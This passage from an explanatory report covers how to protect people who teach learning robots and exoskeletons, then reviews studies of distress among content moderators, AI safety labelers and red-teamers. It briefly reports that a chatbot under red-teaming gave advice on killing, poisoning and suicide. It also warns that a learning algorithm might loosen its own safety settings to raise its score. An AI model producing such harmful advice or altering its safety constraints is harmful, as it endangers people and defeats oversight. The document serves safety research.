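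The gamepad lets the teacher stand back, which is an advantage over pushing the arm by hand. But the robot chooses a new action 20 times a second, so it carries out about 10 actions before a teacher with a half-second reaction time can respond. The software also updates what the robot has learned as it moves, so its behaviour can change in the middle of an attempt. The team trained a real arm on each task in less than an hour, which shortens the teacher's exposure to danger. Even so, the teacher's attention is a weak safeguard if nothing else prevents a bad action from causing an injury.

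### Limits that hold while the robot learns

Later research offers several ways to protect the teacher without knowing in advance what the robot will learn.

Compliant control makes an arm yield when someone pushes it. The software makes the arm behave like a chosen combination of mass, spring and damper, so it can feel lighter and softer than it is. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi used this to reduce an arm's effective mass in its direction of travel. A smaller *m* in the formula gives a larger *v*, so the arm could move faster while staying within the contact limits. They tested this in simulations of a simple three-joint arm and a Franka arm, a model common in research labs.

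Compliance makes teaching by touch easier, but it may act too late to protect someone in a collision. In the example of the freely moving hand, the contact force would peak after about 4 milliseconds. If the controller takes longer than that to sense the contact and respond, the hand takes the impact of the arm's real mass. A soft cover or a physically lighter arm does not have this delay.

Another approach limits the robot's energy. Engineers can give the controller an "energy tank", a variable that tracks how much more energy it may put into the arm. Actions that add energy drain the tank, and the controller must limit those actions when the tank is empty. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) applies this idea to the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066.

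Energy tanks suit learning robots because the energy limit does not depend on the robot's task. Zanella and colleagues describe work in which a robot trained by trial and error learned to stay within an energy budget, and they note that such a budget can apply during training as well as afterwards. If the budget is too small, the robot stops before finishing its task, and if it is too large, the tank provides almost no protection. Even a modest amount of energy can be dangerous if the robot releases it all at once.

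A safety filter sits between the learned behaviour and the motors. It receives the action that the robot has chosen, checks it against a safety rule, and changes it as little as possible if it would break the rule. Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin is left. The margin, *h*, could be the permitted speed minus the current speed. The filter then enforces this condition:

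rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Suppose the permitted speed is 0.16 m/s, the arm is moving at 0.10 m/s and α is 5 per second. The margin is 0.06 m/s, so the arm may accelerate by at most 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 m/s². If the learned behaviour calls for 1 m/s², the filter cuts it to 0.3. At 0.15 m/s it allows at most 0.05 m/s², and at the limit it allows no further acceleration. The filter works without information about the robot's goal, so it can be used even when nobody knows what that goal is.

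To work well, a filter needs the right speed limit and an accurate model of the arm. The right limit depends on which part of the body is at risk and whether that part could get trapped. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations lack sensors that can reliably determine this, so engineers have to assume the worst case and run the robot more slowly. An unexpectedly heavy object in the gripper can make the model of the arm wrong.

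The learning algorithm should not be able to change the safety settings, so that training can't loosen them even if doing so would improve the score. The 2025 standard requires checksums, short codes that show whether the safety settings have been changed. It also sets reliability levels for safety functions. A filter in a laboratory's ordinary control software may work well for months and still not meet those levels.

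Constrained exploration goes further by restricting which actions the robot can try. Engineers might forbid it to enter the space around the teacher's head, or let it vary a demonstrated path by only a few centimetres. This is less wasteful than letting the robot repeatedly choose actions that a filter must then correct. However, it is hard to know which actions are acceptable before anyone has tried them, and with an exoskeleton, a wrong judgment directly affects the wearer's body.

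### When the teacher wears the robot

When an exoskeleton such as the powered leg frame described earlier learns from its wearer's ratings, the person at risk also provides the feedback. The wearer can't step back from a bad movement, and separation monitoring doesn't apply. ISO 10218 also offers little help, since Part 2 excludes aids for people with physical impairments and machines that lift or transport people.

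Li, Tucker and colleagues (2021) developed Region of Interest Active Learning (ROIAL) to address this problem while learning how a wearer feels about many different gaits, or ways of walking. Finding a single comfortable gait would be easier, because the software could stay close to gaits the wearer already liked. Mapping preferences more widely means trying less familiar gaits, some of which could be painful or frightening.

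Each gait in their experiments had four adjustable features: the length of a step, its duration, and how far the pelvis tilted sideways and forwards. The method repeats these steps:

1. The wearer walks with one gait.
2. The wearer says whether it felt better or worse than the previous gait, and places it in one of several ordered categories, from bad to good.
3. The software uses all the answers so far to predict how much the wearer would like every other gait, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
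4. It sets aside the gaits that it predicts the wearer would put in the worst category.
5. From a sample of the remaining gaits, it picks the one whose rating should teach it the most.

The fourth step provides the protection. The software keeps a gait in the "region of interest" if it passes this test:

μ + λσ > b

Here μ is the predicted rating, σ is the uncertainty, and *b* is the boundary between the worst category and the next one up. The researchers choose λ, which determines how cautious the method is. Suppose a gait has a predicted rating of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and the boundary is 0. With λ at 0.5, the result is 0.45, so the wearer may have to try the gait. With λ at −0.5, the result is −0.05, and the software avoids it. A negative λ therefore keeps the software from testing an unfamiliar gait on a person unless its predicted rating is high enough to offset the uncertainty,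 whereas a positive λ makes such tests more likely.

Li and colleagues tested ROIAL in simulation and then with three non-disabled people who walked in a lower-body exoskeleton. The software mapped each person's preferences across the four features from a limited number of walks. It found that the participants shared some preferences and differed on others, and it identified which features had affected their ratings most.

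Three people are far too few to show that the method prevents injuries, and the study was not designed to measure that. The protection also relies on predictions, so it can fail, especially at the start. The software cannot estimate the boundary well until the wearer has felt a few bad gaits near or beyond it.

Ratings are also an incomplete measure of safety. Many people who would benefit most from an exoskeleton have a spinal cord injury and limited feeling in their legs. They might rate a gait as comfortable while it damages their skin or overloads a joint. The device therefore needs to limit joint angles and forces regardless of the ratings. Within those limits, the wearer's preferences are a good guide to things engineers can't easily measure, such as whether a gait feels stable.

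Lee, Shetty and colleagues later developed part of this approach in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons using sample efficient active learning* (2023). They adjusted four settings of an ankle exoskeleton by repeatedly asking wearers which of two combinations they preferred. The preferred settings stabilised after an average of 43 comparisons, and wearers chose them over random settings 88 per cent of the time. An ankle device only assists people who can already walk, so a poor setting should be less dangerous than in a frame that carries the wearer's whole weight.

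Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022) combined human preferences with control barrier functions in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*. They used people's judgements to tune how a four-legged robot balanced caution against performance, while the barrier function kept it away from obstacles. The same approach makes sense for exoskeletons. A person can rate the safe options to find the best one, but a mistaken rating should not be able to make a dangerous option available.

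### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most protections for robot arms work by stopping the robot. An arm bolted to a table can lock its brakes and hold its position, and the 2025 standard requires manufacturers to ensure that it stays in a safe position if the power fails. But a humanoid robot has to keep making small adjustments to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person who pressed the stop button, and locking its joints also makes it topple.

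A falling robot can release far more energy than the contact limits allow. If a 60 kg robot collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, it releases about 410 joules. Under the contact model, a person's chest can absorb about 1.6 joules in a brief impact, based on the values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list and the doubled force limit. Only part of the robot's energy would reach someone it fell on, but even one per cent would be more than twice the limit.

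A humanoid needs more than one way to stop. If it is still under control, it could step back, kneel or sit down before the power goes off. That takes time and depends on the same motors and software that may have caused the emergency. If the robot is swinging its arms wildly, cutting the power immediately may still be better. The safety system has to choose between the two very quickly.

A simpler precaution during training is to hang the robot from an overhead frame that catches it when it falls. Teachers can also stay outside the area it could fall across, which for a tall robot extends well beyond its reach. Neither precaution fully protects someone who needs to guide the robot's hands. The problem is worse with exoskeletons, because a wearer who can't stand unaided falls with the machine.

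Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not cover the mobility hazards of a robot arm mounted on a moving platform. In 2025, ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Until engineers have well-tested rules for these machines, a teacher within arm's reach of a humanoid should not assume that the emergency stop makes it safe.

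## Clinical studies of people who review disturbing content

Researchers have to study people who review disturbing content because no formula predicts what months of watching abuse will do to a person. Most of the people they have studied are content moderators. Nearly all the studies rely on questionnaires. One recent study also used diagnostic interviews, and the interviews showed much less PTSD than the questionnaires had suggested.

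### Why viewing at work can count as trauma

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, allows a diagnosis of PTSD only after exposure to "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence". The person may have lived through such an event, witnessed it in person, or learned that it happened to someone close to them. The 2013 edition added a fourth kind of exposure, criterion A4, which covers repeated or extreme exposure to the distressing details of traumatic events. The manual's examples are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse.

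Under A4, pictures and videos count only if the person sees them through work. Pai, Suris and North (2017), in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5*, explain that the previous edition did not say whether media exposure counted, so some researchers treated people who had followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 through the media as exposed to trauma. That made almost everyone in the United States eligible for the diagnosis and led to an estimate of 11 million cases. Some critics wanted to exclude all indirect exposure. They worried that a loose definition would treat normal reactions as illness, according to Weathers, Marx and colleagues (2014) in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in DSM-5*. A4 is a compromise that covers professionals who are never in danger themselves but repeatedly deal with the consequences of violence.

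The psychological case for A4 is that people can learn fear by watching others come to harm. Gauthier and colleagues note that this involves the amygdala, a part of the brain that is also central to learning fear from direct experience. They add that watching others come to harm is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than being physically threatened oneself. But a moderator may see hundreds of disturbing images in a day, far more than most people witness in a lifetime.

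Restricting A4 to work is partly a practical choice. *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor* cites research that associated media exposure to the Boston Marathon bombings with more acute stress than being there. An employee and a member of the public could react the same way to the same video, but A4 would cover only the employee.

DSM-5 also dropped the requirement that the person felt intense fear, helplessness or horror at the time. *Work-related adverse events leaving their mark*, a study of Dutch gynaecologists, reports that professionals sometimes developed symptoms without having felt any of these. A moderator who stays calm through a shift can therefore still qualify for a PTSD diagnosis.

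A4 fits red-teamers less well. It refers to details of traumatic events, but when a chatbot invents a description of torture, the torture never happened. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether reading such a description qualifies, however upsetting it is.

Besides exposure to trauma, a diagnosis of PTSD requires symptoms that are linked to the trauma, last more than a month and cause serious distress or difficulty in daily life. Most people exposed to trauma recover, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a figure of 4 per cent for those who develop PTSD. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient at a Barcelona hospital who developed PTSD from moderating. A single case can show that this happens, but estimating how often requires a study of many moderators.

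### A study with diagnostic interviews

Gauthier and colleagues collected their data between June 2021 and August 2024. Microsoft paid for the research, but they say the company had no part in its design or analysis.

The researchers first surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors and were recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Participants had moderated for at least six hours a week for at least three months. They averaged three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had reviewed child abuse content. In the previous two weeks, they had experienced an average of 13 intrusive memories (unwanted thoughts or images that came back to them) from work.

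The second study took place around Seattle and compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Everyone filled in the questionnaires and was interviewed by a trainee clinical psychologist. The trainees had to reach a set standard of accuracy before starting, and licensed psychologists reviewed their judgements every week. The team repeated the assessments three months later.

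| Measure | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, interview | Not measured | 5.3% (1 person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | Not measured | 15.8% (3 people) | 0% |
| Past major depression, interview | Not measured | 57.9% | 26.9% |
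| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, questionnaire | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Of the 166 international moderators, 90 reported a trauma that met the DSM-5 definition, and 43 of those 90 scored above the threshold for PTSD. The right figure for the moderators as a group is therefore 25.9 per cent. The paper's figure of 47.8 per cent is the share of those 90, although in one place the paper describes it as about half the sample.

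In the US study, the two groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaires for PTSD and depression, but the interviews did show differences. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. One case in the comparison group would have cut it to about four. By the three-month follow-up, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression or mood disorders. Moderators now reported more intrusive memories from work than the comparison group, which they had not done at the start. One moderator met the criteria for PTSD, as in the first round of interviews.

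Interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average, at 5.61 points out of 80 compared with 0.04. Part of this gap may arise because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and they found just one such person in the comparison group. The other 25 seem to have counted as zero, although 17 or 18 people in that group had reported a qualifying trauma on the questionnaire. The moderators' average was also low, so the difference is weaker evidence of illness than it first appears.

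Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison group. Customer support can also be stressful, so comparing moderators with support workers may hide some of the harm from moderation. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco report that half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their well-being. The moderators' employer offered them a specially designed well-being service, which may have helped.

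### Why the questionnaires flagged more people

Among the 19 US moderators, the questionnaire flagged five for probable PTSD, and the interviewers diagnosed it in one. This is the study's most important result, because most published rates for moderators come from questionnaires.

Studies of other groups have found similar gaps between questionnaire and interview results. For *Prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder and common mental disorders in health-care workers*, Scott, Stevelink and colleagues (2023) surveyed NHS staff in England during the pandemic. The estimated rate of PTSD was 25.4 per cent based on a short questionnaire and 7.9 per cent based on interviews with a smaller group. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Prevalence and Risk of Recurrence* found that the average rate among heart patients was 16 per cent in studies that used questionnaires and 4 per cent in those that used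 interviews.

Screening questionnaires are meant to miss as few ill people as possible, so they also flag many who are not ill. The depression questionnaire that Gauthier and colleagues used is a good example. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* cites a large analysis in which it caught 88 per cent of people whom interviewers diagnosed with depression and correctly cleared 86 per cent of the rest. Suppose 100 people in a workforce of 1,000 are depressed:

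- The questionnaire flags 88 of the 100 who are depressed.
- It also flags 14 per cent of the other 900, which is 126 people.
- In total it flags 214 people, of whom only 41 per cent are depressed.

The reported rate would be 21.4 per cent, more than twice the true rate. False alarms inflate the reported rate less when the illness is common, so they may not fully explain the depression figures for moderators. If the three US moderators with a mood disorder were the only ones who were depressed, the questionnaire should have flagged about five of the 19, but it flagged eight. The difference could be due to chance, or the questionnaire may be less accurate for people with the headaches, tiredness and poor sleep that many moderators report.

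The questions may also explain part of the gap for PTSD. Poor sleep, irritability and trouble concentrating all add to the score, and someone filling in a form may tick them without considering whether they began with a particular event. The questionnaire also asked about trauma at any point in life. An interviewer can ask what happened, when each symptom started, and whether it is related to the job.

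The interviews found one case among 19 people, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. People may also hide symptoms from an interviewer, especially if they worry that their employer will find out. But the same 19 people completed both assessments, so the gap between the results can't be due to differences between samples. The evidence suggests that about a quarter of moderators report enough symptoms to need a proper assessment, but it doesn't show that a quarter have PTSD.

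Comparisons with the general public also exaggerate the gap. Gauthier and colleagues compared their questionnaire results with national PTSD rates of at most 8.4 per cent, from surveys that used diagnostic interviews. Their own comparison group is a fairer benchmark because its members filled in the same questionnaires, and 15.4 per cent of them scored above the PTSD threshold.

### Does more exposure do more harm?

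Gauthier and colleagues argue that exposure alone does not explain who becomes ill, and they emphasise working conditions and coping. In their international sample, how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing material did not independently predict the severity of their PTSD or depression symptoms. Two surveys led by the psychologist Ruth Spence seem to contradict this finding, because people who saw distressing material daily were worse off than those who rarely did.

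For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. They measured distress on a 40-point scale and adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the job. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 3.35 points higher than those who saw it less than once a month. The difference fell to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers also adjusted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The difference in secondary trauma symptoms also shrank and lost statistical significance after this adjustment.

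Spence and DeMarco repeated the survey at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. People exposed daily again reported more distress, scoring 4.68 points higher than those exposed less than monthly. People exposed weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those exposed less often, so the results look more like a single jump at daily exposure than the dose-response effect Spence and DeMarco describe, in which harm rises with exposure. In the earlier survey, the link disappeared after adjusting for support from colleagues and guilt about breaks. This analysis did not adjust for either, so it can't show whether the link would have disappeared here too.

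Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team compared. Spence's team asked how often people saw distressing material and included many who seldom did. Gauthier and colleagues asked for hours per day and recruited only people who regularly moderated such material. Most of their participants would probably fall into Spence's daily group. Going from occasional to daily exposure may do harm even if going from two hours a day to three makes little difference.

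The limited range of hours also made an effect hard to detect. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, perhaps because employers capped their exposure. Each additional hour was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire, where 27.5 counts as probable PTSD, but the margin of error ran from a decrease of 0.64 to an increase of 1.91. At the upper end, four extra hours would add nearly eight points. Because the study does not rule out a substantial effect, and Gauthier and colleagues say a stronger relationship could appear at longer hours, the result does not justify extending shifts.

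Gauthier and colleagues may have underestimated the harm of longer hours because they adjusted for how many intrusive memories people had and how distressing these were. Intrusive memories are a symptom of PTSD. If longer hours cause more of them, comparing only people with similar intrusive memories removes part of that effect.

The controls in the 2024 survey raise a similar problem. If companies that show moderators the worst material every day also support them badly, adjusting for support gives a fairer estimate of the effect of exposure. But if exposure makes people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about resting, the adjustment hides real harm. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that trouble switching off from work could be a symptom of distress. They also suggest that exposure does less harm to people with supportive colleagues, but they did not test this.

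The evidence on working conditions is no stronger than the evidence on exposure. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, people who rated their workplace culture as poor were more depressed, but culture did not predict PTSD, and in the US study it predicted neither condition three months later. A depressed person may also judge the same workplace more harshly. The most consistent predictor was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", which is close to a measure of depression itself. Avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking to escape stress, also predicted both conditions at follow-up. Most plausibly, regular exposure and poor working conditions both do harm, but these studies don't show which an employer should fix first.

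### Who the studies miss

People who are suffering may be more eager to answer a survey about their mental health. *High Psychological Impact of Covid‐19 on French Healthcare Workers* warns that recruiting through social media may have inflated its rates for this reason, and the 2024 moderator survey used similar recruitment. Nobody knows how many moderators saw that survey and ignored it. Spence and DeMarco reduced the problem by getting answers from 160 of a company's roughly 200 moderators. A third had scores associated with clinical depression, compared with nearly half in the earlier survey. Self-selection could explain the difference, but Spence and DeMarco's group also saw distressing material less often.

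Recruitment can also bias results toward underestimating harm. Avoiding reminders is a symptom of PTSD, so some of the worst-affected people may not want to answer questions about their work.

Studies of current employees also miss people who left because the work made them ill. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-worker effect. It may explain why Spence and colleagues found no link between time in the job and distress. Employers can add to the effect by screening applicants, so findings about their moderators don't reliably predict how the work would affect a random group of people.

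*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) is one of the longest studies to follow the same moderators over time. The researchers, who work for the outsourcing company TaskUs, compared surveys of 311 of its moderators from their first three months in the job, from months 5 to 10 and from months 11 to 16. All of the moderators had passed a psychological screening before they were hired and had access to a resilience programme. Their average secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.1 points in the first period to 21.2 in the last, on a scale from 10 to 50.

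However, only 131 of the 311 had results for the last period. Those 131 had started at 20.2 points, so their scores rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant. The other 180 must have started at about 21.8, based on the published averages, so they were slightly more distressed from the beginning. The healthy-worker effect would predict this, though a difference so small could be due to chance. Savio and colleagues could not tell which of the 180 had left the company, which had skipped the survey and which had joined too late to reach the final period.

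Burnout also rose slightly among the 131, from 16.9 to 18.0 points, although the paper's summary describes it as declining. Both scores are in the scale's low range. The study is some evidence that screened and supported moderators do not generally deteriorate quickly, but it had no comparison group and provides little information about people who left or about what happens after several years.

None of these studies measured people's mental health before they began moderating. Even the first TaskUs survey came after an average of two months in the job. This makes it especially hard to interpret Gauthier and colleagues' finding that 11 of the 19 US moderators had experienced major depression at some point. The depression may have come before the job, and people with a history of it may be more likely to take or stay in such work. To find out, researchers would need to assess recruits before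 their first shift and keep following them after they leave.

### Safety labelers and red-teamers

Clinical evidence on people who review harmful material to train AI is much scarcer. Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group included labelers, but only those who did not expect distressing content. Someone who rates a chatbot's descriptions of child abuse would have fitted neither group in the study. They would expect distressing content, so they could not join the comparison group, and they would not meet the definition of a moderator, which included deciding whether to remove content from a product.

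Gauthier and colleagues draw on research about content moderators to suggest that red-teamers could face similar risks, and Pendse and colleagues also rely on moderation research. But no published study appears to have used diagnostic interviews to measure how many safety labelers or red-teamers have PTSD or depression. Some AI projects have surveyed their own workers' mood. These surveys can reveal distress but can't establish a diagnosis. Medical diagnoses submitted in lawsuits can show that particular workers became ill, but claimants aren't representative enough to show how common illness is among all workers.

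For now, the findings on content moderators are a good reason to offer safety labelers and red-teamers a confidential assessment, especially if they see disturbing material every day.

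## Well-being measured during labelling and red-teaming projects

Some AI developers and university researchers have asked people how they felt while rating or provoking a model's output. These surveys measure reactions to the work directly, rather than inferring them from studies of moderators. The results range from almost no distress to a sharp rise in distress within 45 minutes. The differences are partly due to the tasks and, more than one might expect, to how the researchers counted the answers.

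### DeepMind's surveys in 2021 and 2022

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind provided an early example in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They tested ways to stop a language model from producing toxic text, which they defined as language rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The model was tiny by today's standards and only continued the text it was given. Raters read an opening passage from the web and the model's continuation, then judged how toxic the continuation was.

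The raters were contractors on Google's internal labelling service, which paid them by the hour. They had about an hour of training, including a module on well-being. They could split their time between this task and harmless ones, or refuse it, and some did. The researchers also limited how much toxic text the raters saw. An automatic classifier scored every sample, and no more than 30 per cent could score above 0.5, meaning more likely toxic than not.

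Despite these precautions, most raters surveyed said the task had harmed their well-being more than similar work without toxic language: 30.2 per cent answered "much more" and 32.1 per cent "a bit more". Another 26.4 per cent said the effect was about the same, and 11.3 per cent said it was smaller.

These percentages correspond exactly to 16, 17, 14 and 6 people out of 53, so the well-known figure of 30 per cent represents about 16 people. The paper mentions a pool of 49 raters, but a few people from the pilot, or some who later dropped out, may also have answered.

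The figure also reflects each rater's worst moment, because Welbl and colleagues counted only the most negative answer each person gave. Raters answered after their first 100 judgements and then roughly every 2 hours and 45 minutes. If every rater had a 10 per cent chance of answering "much more" on any one occasion, 10 per cent would be in that category after one survey and 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶) after six, or about 14 hours of work. This method is reasonable for finding out whether anyone had a bad time, but it is a poor measure of a typical shift.

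DeepMind asked a similar question a year later and got a very different answer (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). It trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats. The raters were UK crowdworkers with university degrees. In the probing task, a form of red-teaming, each person received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then reported whether it had. In a separate rating task, people read finished conversations and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

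The 2021 results worried the DeepMind team, so it first ran two pilots of the probing task, with 20 and 100 raters. Seven people said the task had affected them less than similar tasks without harmful language, and seven said about the same. The other 106 said they did not think they had seen any harmful language. Nobody reported a worse effect, so the team expanded the task and kept asking raters how it affected them.

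| Survey | Task | What the researchers counted | Worse than similar harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Rating text continuations | Each person's most negative answer | 62.3% |
| Glaese and colleagues, pilots | Provoking a chatbot | 120 raters | 0% |
| Glaese and colleagues, main probing task | Provoking a chatbot | 533 completed surveys | 2.3% (12) |
| Glaese and colleagues, rating task | Reading and judging conversations | 209 raters | 6.2% (13) |

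### Why the two surveys disagree

Unlike the 2021 survey, the 2022 survey let people answer that they had not been exposed to harmful language. Someone who had seen nothing upsetting in 2021 would presumably have answered "the same", so the missing option could not have pushed many people into the "more" categories.

However, the extra option affects how to read the 2.3 per cent, because many of the 533 surveys probably came from people who saw nothing harmful. If exposure was as rare as in the pilots, where 14 of 120 people saw harmful language, only about 62 of the surveys came from people who saw any, and the 12 bad reports would be 19 per cent of those. That is still far below 62 per cent, but it is a more useful estimate of how often harmful material leads to a bad report.

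The severity of the material probably matters a great deal. In 2021, the researchers deliberately selected extra text with high toxicity scores, and a quarter of the opening passages were toxic. The people probing Sparrow saw nasty text only if they wrote it or the chatbot produced it, which it usually didn't. In the conversations DeepMind collected for training, raters judged that the chatbot had broken the rule against threats 9 per cent of the time and the rule against insults 14 per cent.

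Some of the "harm" rules also had nothing to do with abuse. DeepMind included four rules against pretending to be human among them, such as one against claiming to have a body. These four received 11,904 ratings in the training data, compared with 3,510 for the seven rules on hate and stereotypes. If the survey followed those tasks as well, that would help explain why most people reported no harmful language. But among 566 conversations that tested a general rule against harm, the researchers found five in which the chatbot gave advice on killing or poisoning people and three in which it gave advice on suicide.

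The unit of counting also differs. The main probing figure is a share of surveys, and one person could complete several. Someone with one bad session and nine good ones would add one bad report out of ten in 2022, but would have counted as a bad case in 2021.

Glaese and colleagues were surprised by the improvement and warned against comparing the studies directly. They suggest that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip tasks may have helped, but they did not test this. The explanation is incomplete at best, because the 2021 raters could also mix in harmless work and opt out. Self-selection may have mattered more, since crowdworkers pick their tasks from a list and people who expect to be upset may never start.

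In both surveys, people compared the work with harmless work, so neither shows how distressed anyone was. Someone who answered "much more" may still have felt very little distress if harmless work caused almost none. Glaese and colleagues also report no substantial effect for "most harm rules", which suggests that some rules were worse than others. A total that combines rules about threats with rules about claiming to have a body would hide such differences.

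A higher share of people reported a worse effect after reading conversations (6.2 per cent) than after provoking them (2.3 per cent), which runs against the idea that writing harmful material is worse than reading it. Control may be part of the reason. People who started a conversation chose how far to take it and could skip a rule before writing anything, whereas raters had already read a conversation when they decided whether to skip it. Two raters said they had skipped a conversation about sex because it made them uncomfortable, and another mentioned one about suicide.

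### Anthropic's survey of reviewers

The published survey figures from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, which had 324 crowdworkers, come from a follow-up task rather than the red-teaming itself. In that task, people read other people's red-teaming conversations, judged how successful the attacks were and labelled the kinds of harm. The project still has a reputation for showing that red-teamers enjoy their work. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that their red team liked the task and had no significant negative emotions, and Pendse and colleagues later repeated that these red-teamers felt positively about it.

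The survey produced 49 responses from a pool of 15 reviewers. It asked how far the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages for negative emotions were close to zero:

- Upset: 0.31
- Ashamed, nervous and afraid: 0.24 each
- Hostile: 0.16

"Attentive" scored highest, at 1.73, followed by "active" at 1.33. "Inspired" averaged 0.92. Reviewers also left enthusiastic comments, and one called the tasks "so fun".

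An average of 0.31 can hide a few bad experiences. Across 49 responses, it amounts to a total of about 15 points, which could come from fifteen responses of 1 or from three responses of 4 and one of 3, with the rest zero. The responses were also anonymous, so nobody could track whether the work was wearing down individual reviewers over time.

The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it by hand through a shared chat channel, which made the responses irregular. Reviewers who felt bad could ignore it, and those who answered had good reason to be positive because they were in daily contact with the researchers who gave them work. The results are reasonable evidence that a small, well-supported group tolerated reading harmful text. Ganguli and colleagues provide no comparable figures for the 307 red-teamers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

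The reviewers also had better working conditions. Before the project, the researchers interviewed people who had dealt with worker safety at large technology companies and turned their advice into working rules. They gave everyone a specific warning about the content. They told red-teamers to take breaks, go for a walk or talk to a friend, and set a limit on their time with the material. Reviewers could also preview and skip conversations, and use the chat channel for support.

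The two groups differed most in pay. The interviewees had recommended paying for time, because quotas add pressure to already stressful work. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour. Workers on Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working faster, and following the advice to rest lowered their hourly pay.

Anthropic gave reviewers the stronger protection because it considered their task potentially riskier, since they had to read harmful conversations they had not written. DeepMind's figures for reading harmful conversations and for provoking them are consistent with that judgement, though neither company set out to compare the two tasks.

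Many crowdworkers have less protection than people on projects with ethics reviews and well-being budgets. *Locating Risk* reports that the field has no standard procedure for warning crowdworkers about risks to their well-being. *Worker Discretion Advised* describes design sessions with 11 workers, 15 task creators and 3 representatives of crowdwork platforms, in which the groups disagreed about how to communicate the risk. Surveys from the better-protected projects may therefore make the work look easier than it usually is.

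### Provoking prejudice against one's own group

In a study by Kim and colleagues, 20 South Koreans tried to make a chatbot express prejudice against people from universities like theirs. Koreans have a derogatory word, *jibangdae*, for these universities outside Seoul, and their graduates often face prejudice when they look for jobs or partners. The study is unusual because it measured participants both before and after the attacks.

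The researchers advertised in two Korean online communities, warning of offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. The study needed people with personal experience of the stereotype, so applicants described how it had hurt or troubled them. They also filled in a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven people who reported any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling.

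This screening favoured people for whom the subject was painful, which probably made distress more likely, but it also removed those who seemed most vulnerable, which probably made severe reactions less likely. The study can't show how a random group of graduates would react or how badly the excluded applicants might have fared.

Each participant joined a video call of two to two and a half hours and received $38. After a 20-minute introduction, they completed the questionnaires, spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice, and completed the questionnaires again. They then had a short guided meditation, an interview and a debriefing. Researchers trained in counselling watched for distress throughout, and anyone could stop early with full pay. One person ended the task ten minutes early. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful.

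| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

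The last two effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics. Collective self-esteem is how people feel about a group they belong to and how they think others see it. The effect size *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which measures how much those changes varied between people. A value of 1.08 means that distress rose consistently, but it doesn't measure how distressed people became. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86 per cent of people, or 17 of the 20, would have become more distressed.

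Kim and colleagues contrast collective self-esteem, which fell, with individual self-esteem, which held steady. They suggest that participants may have protected their view of themselves by treating the pain as a contribution to their group. The data barely support this explanation. Individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and with only 20 people the study could easily have missed a moderate drop. The fall in collective self-esteem was only just significant. It would not be significant at a stricter threshold that allows for testing six measures (0.05 / 6, or about 0.008), although the rises in distress, negative emotions and awareness of stigma would be.

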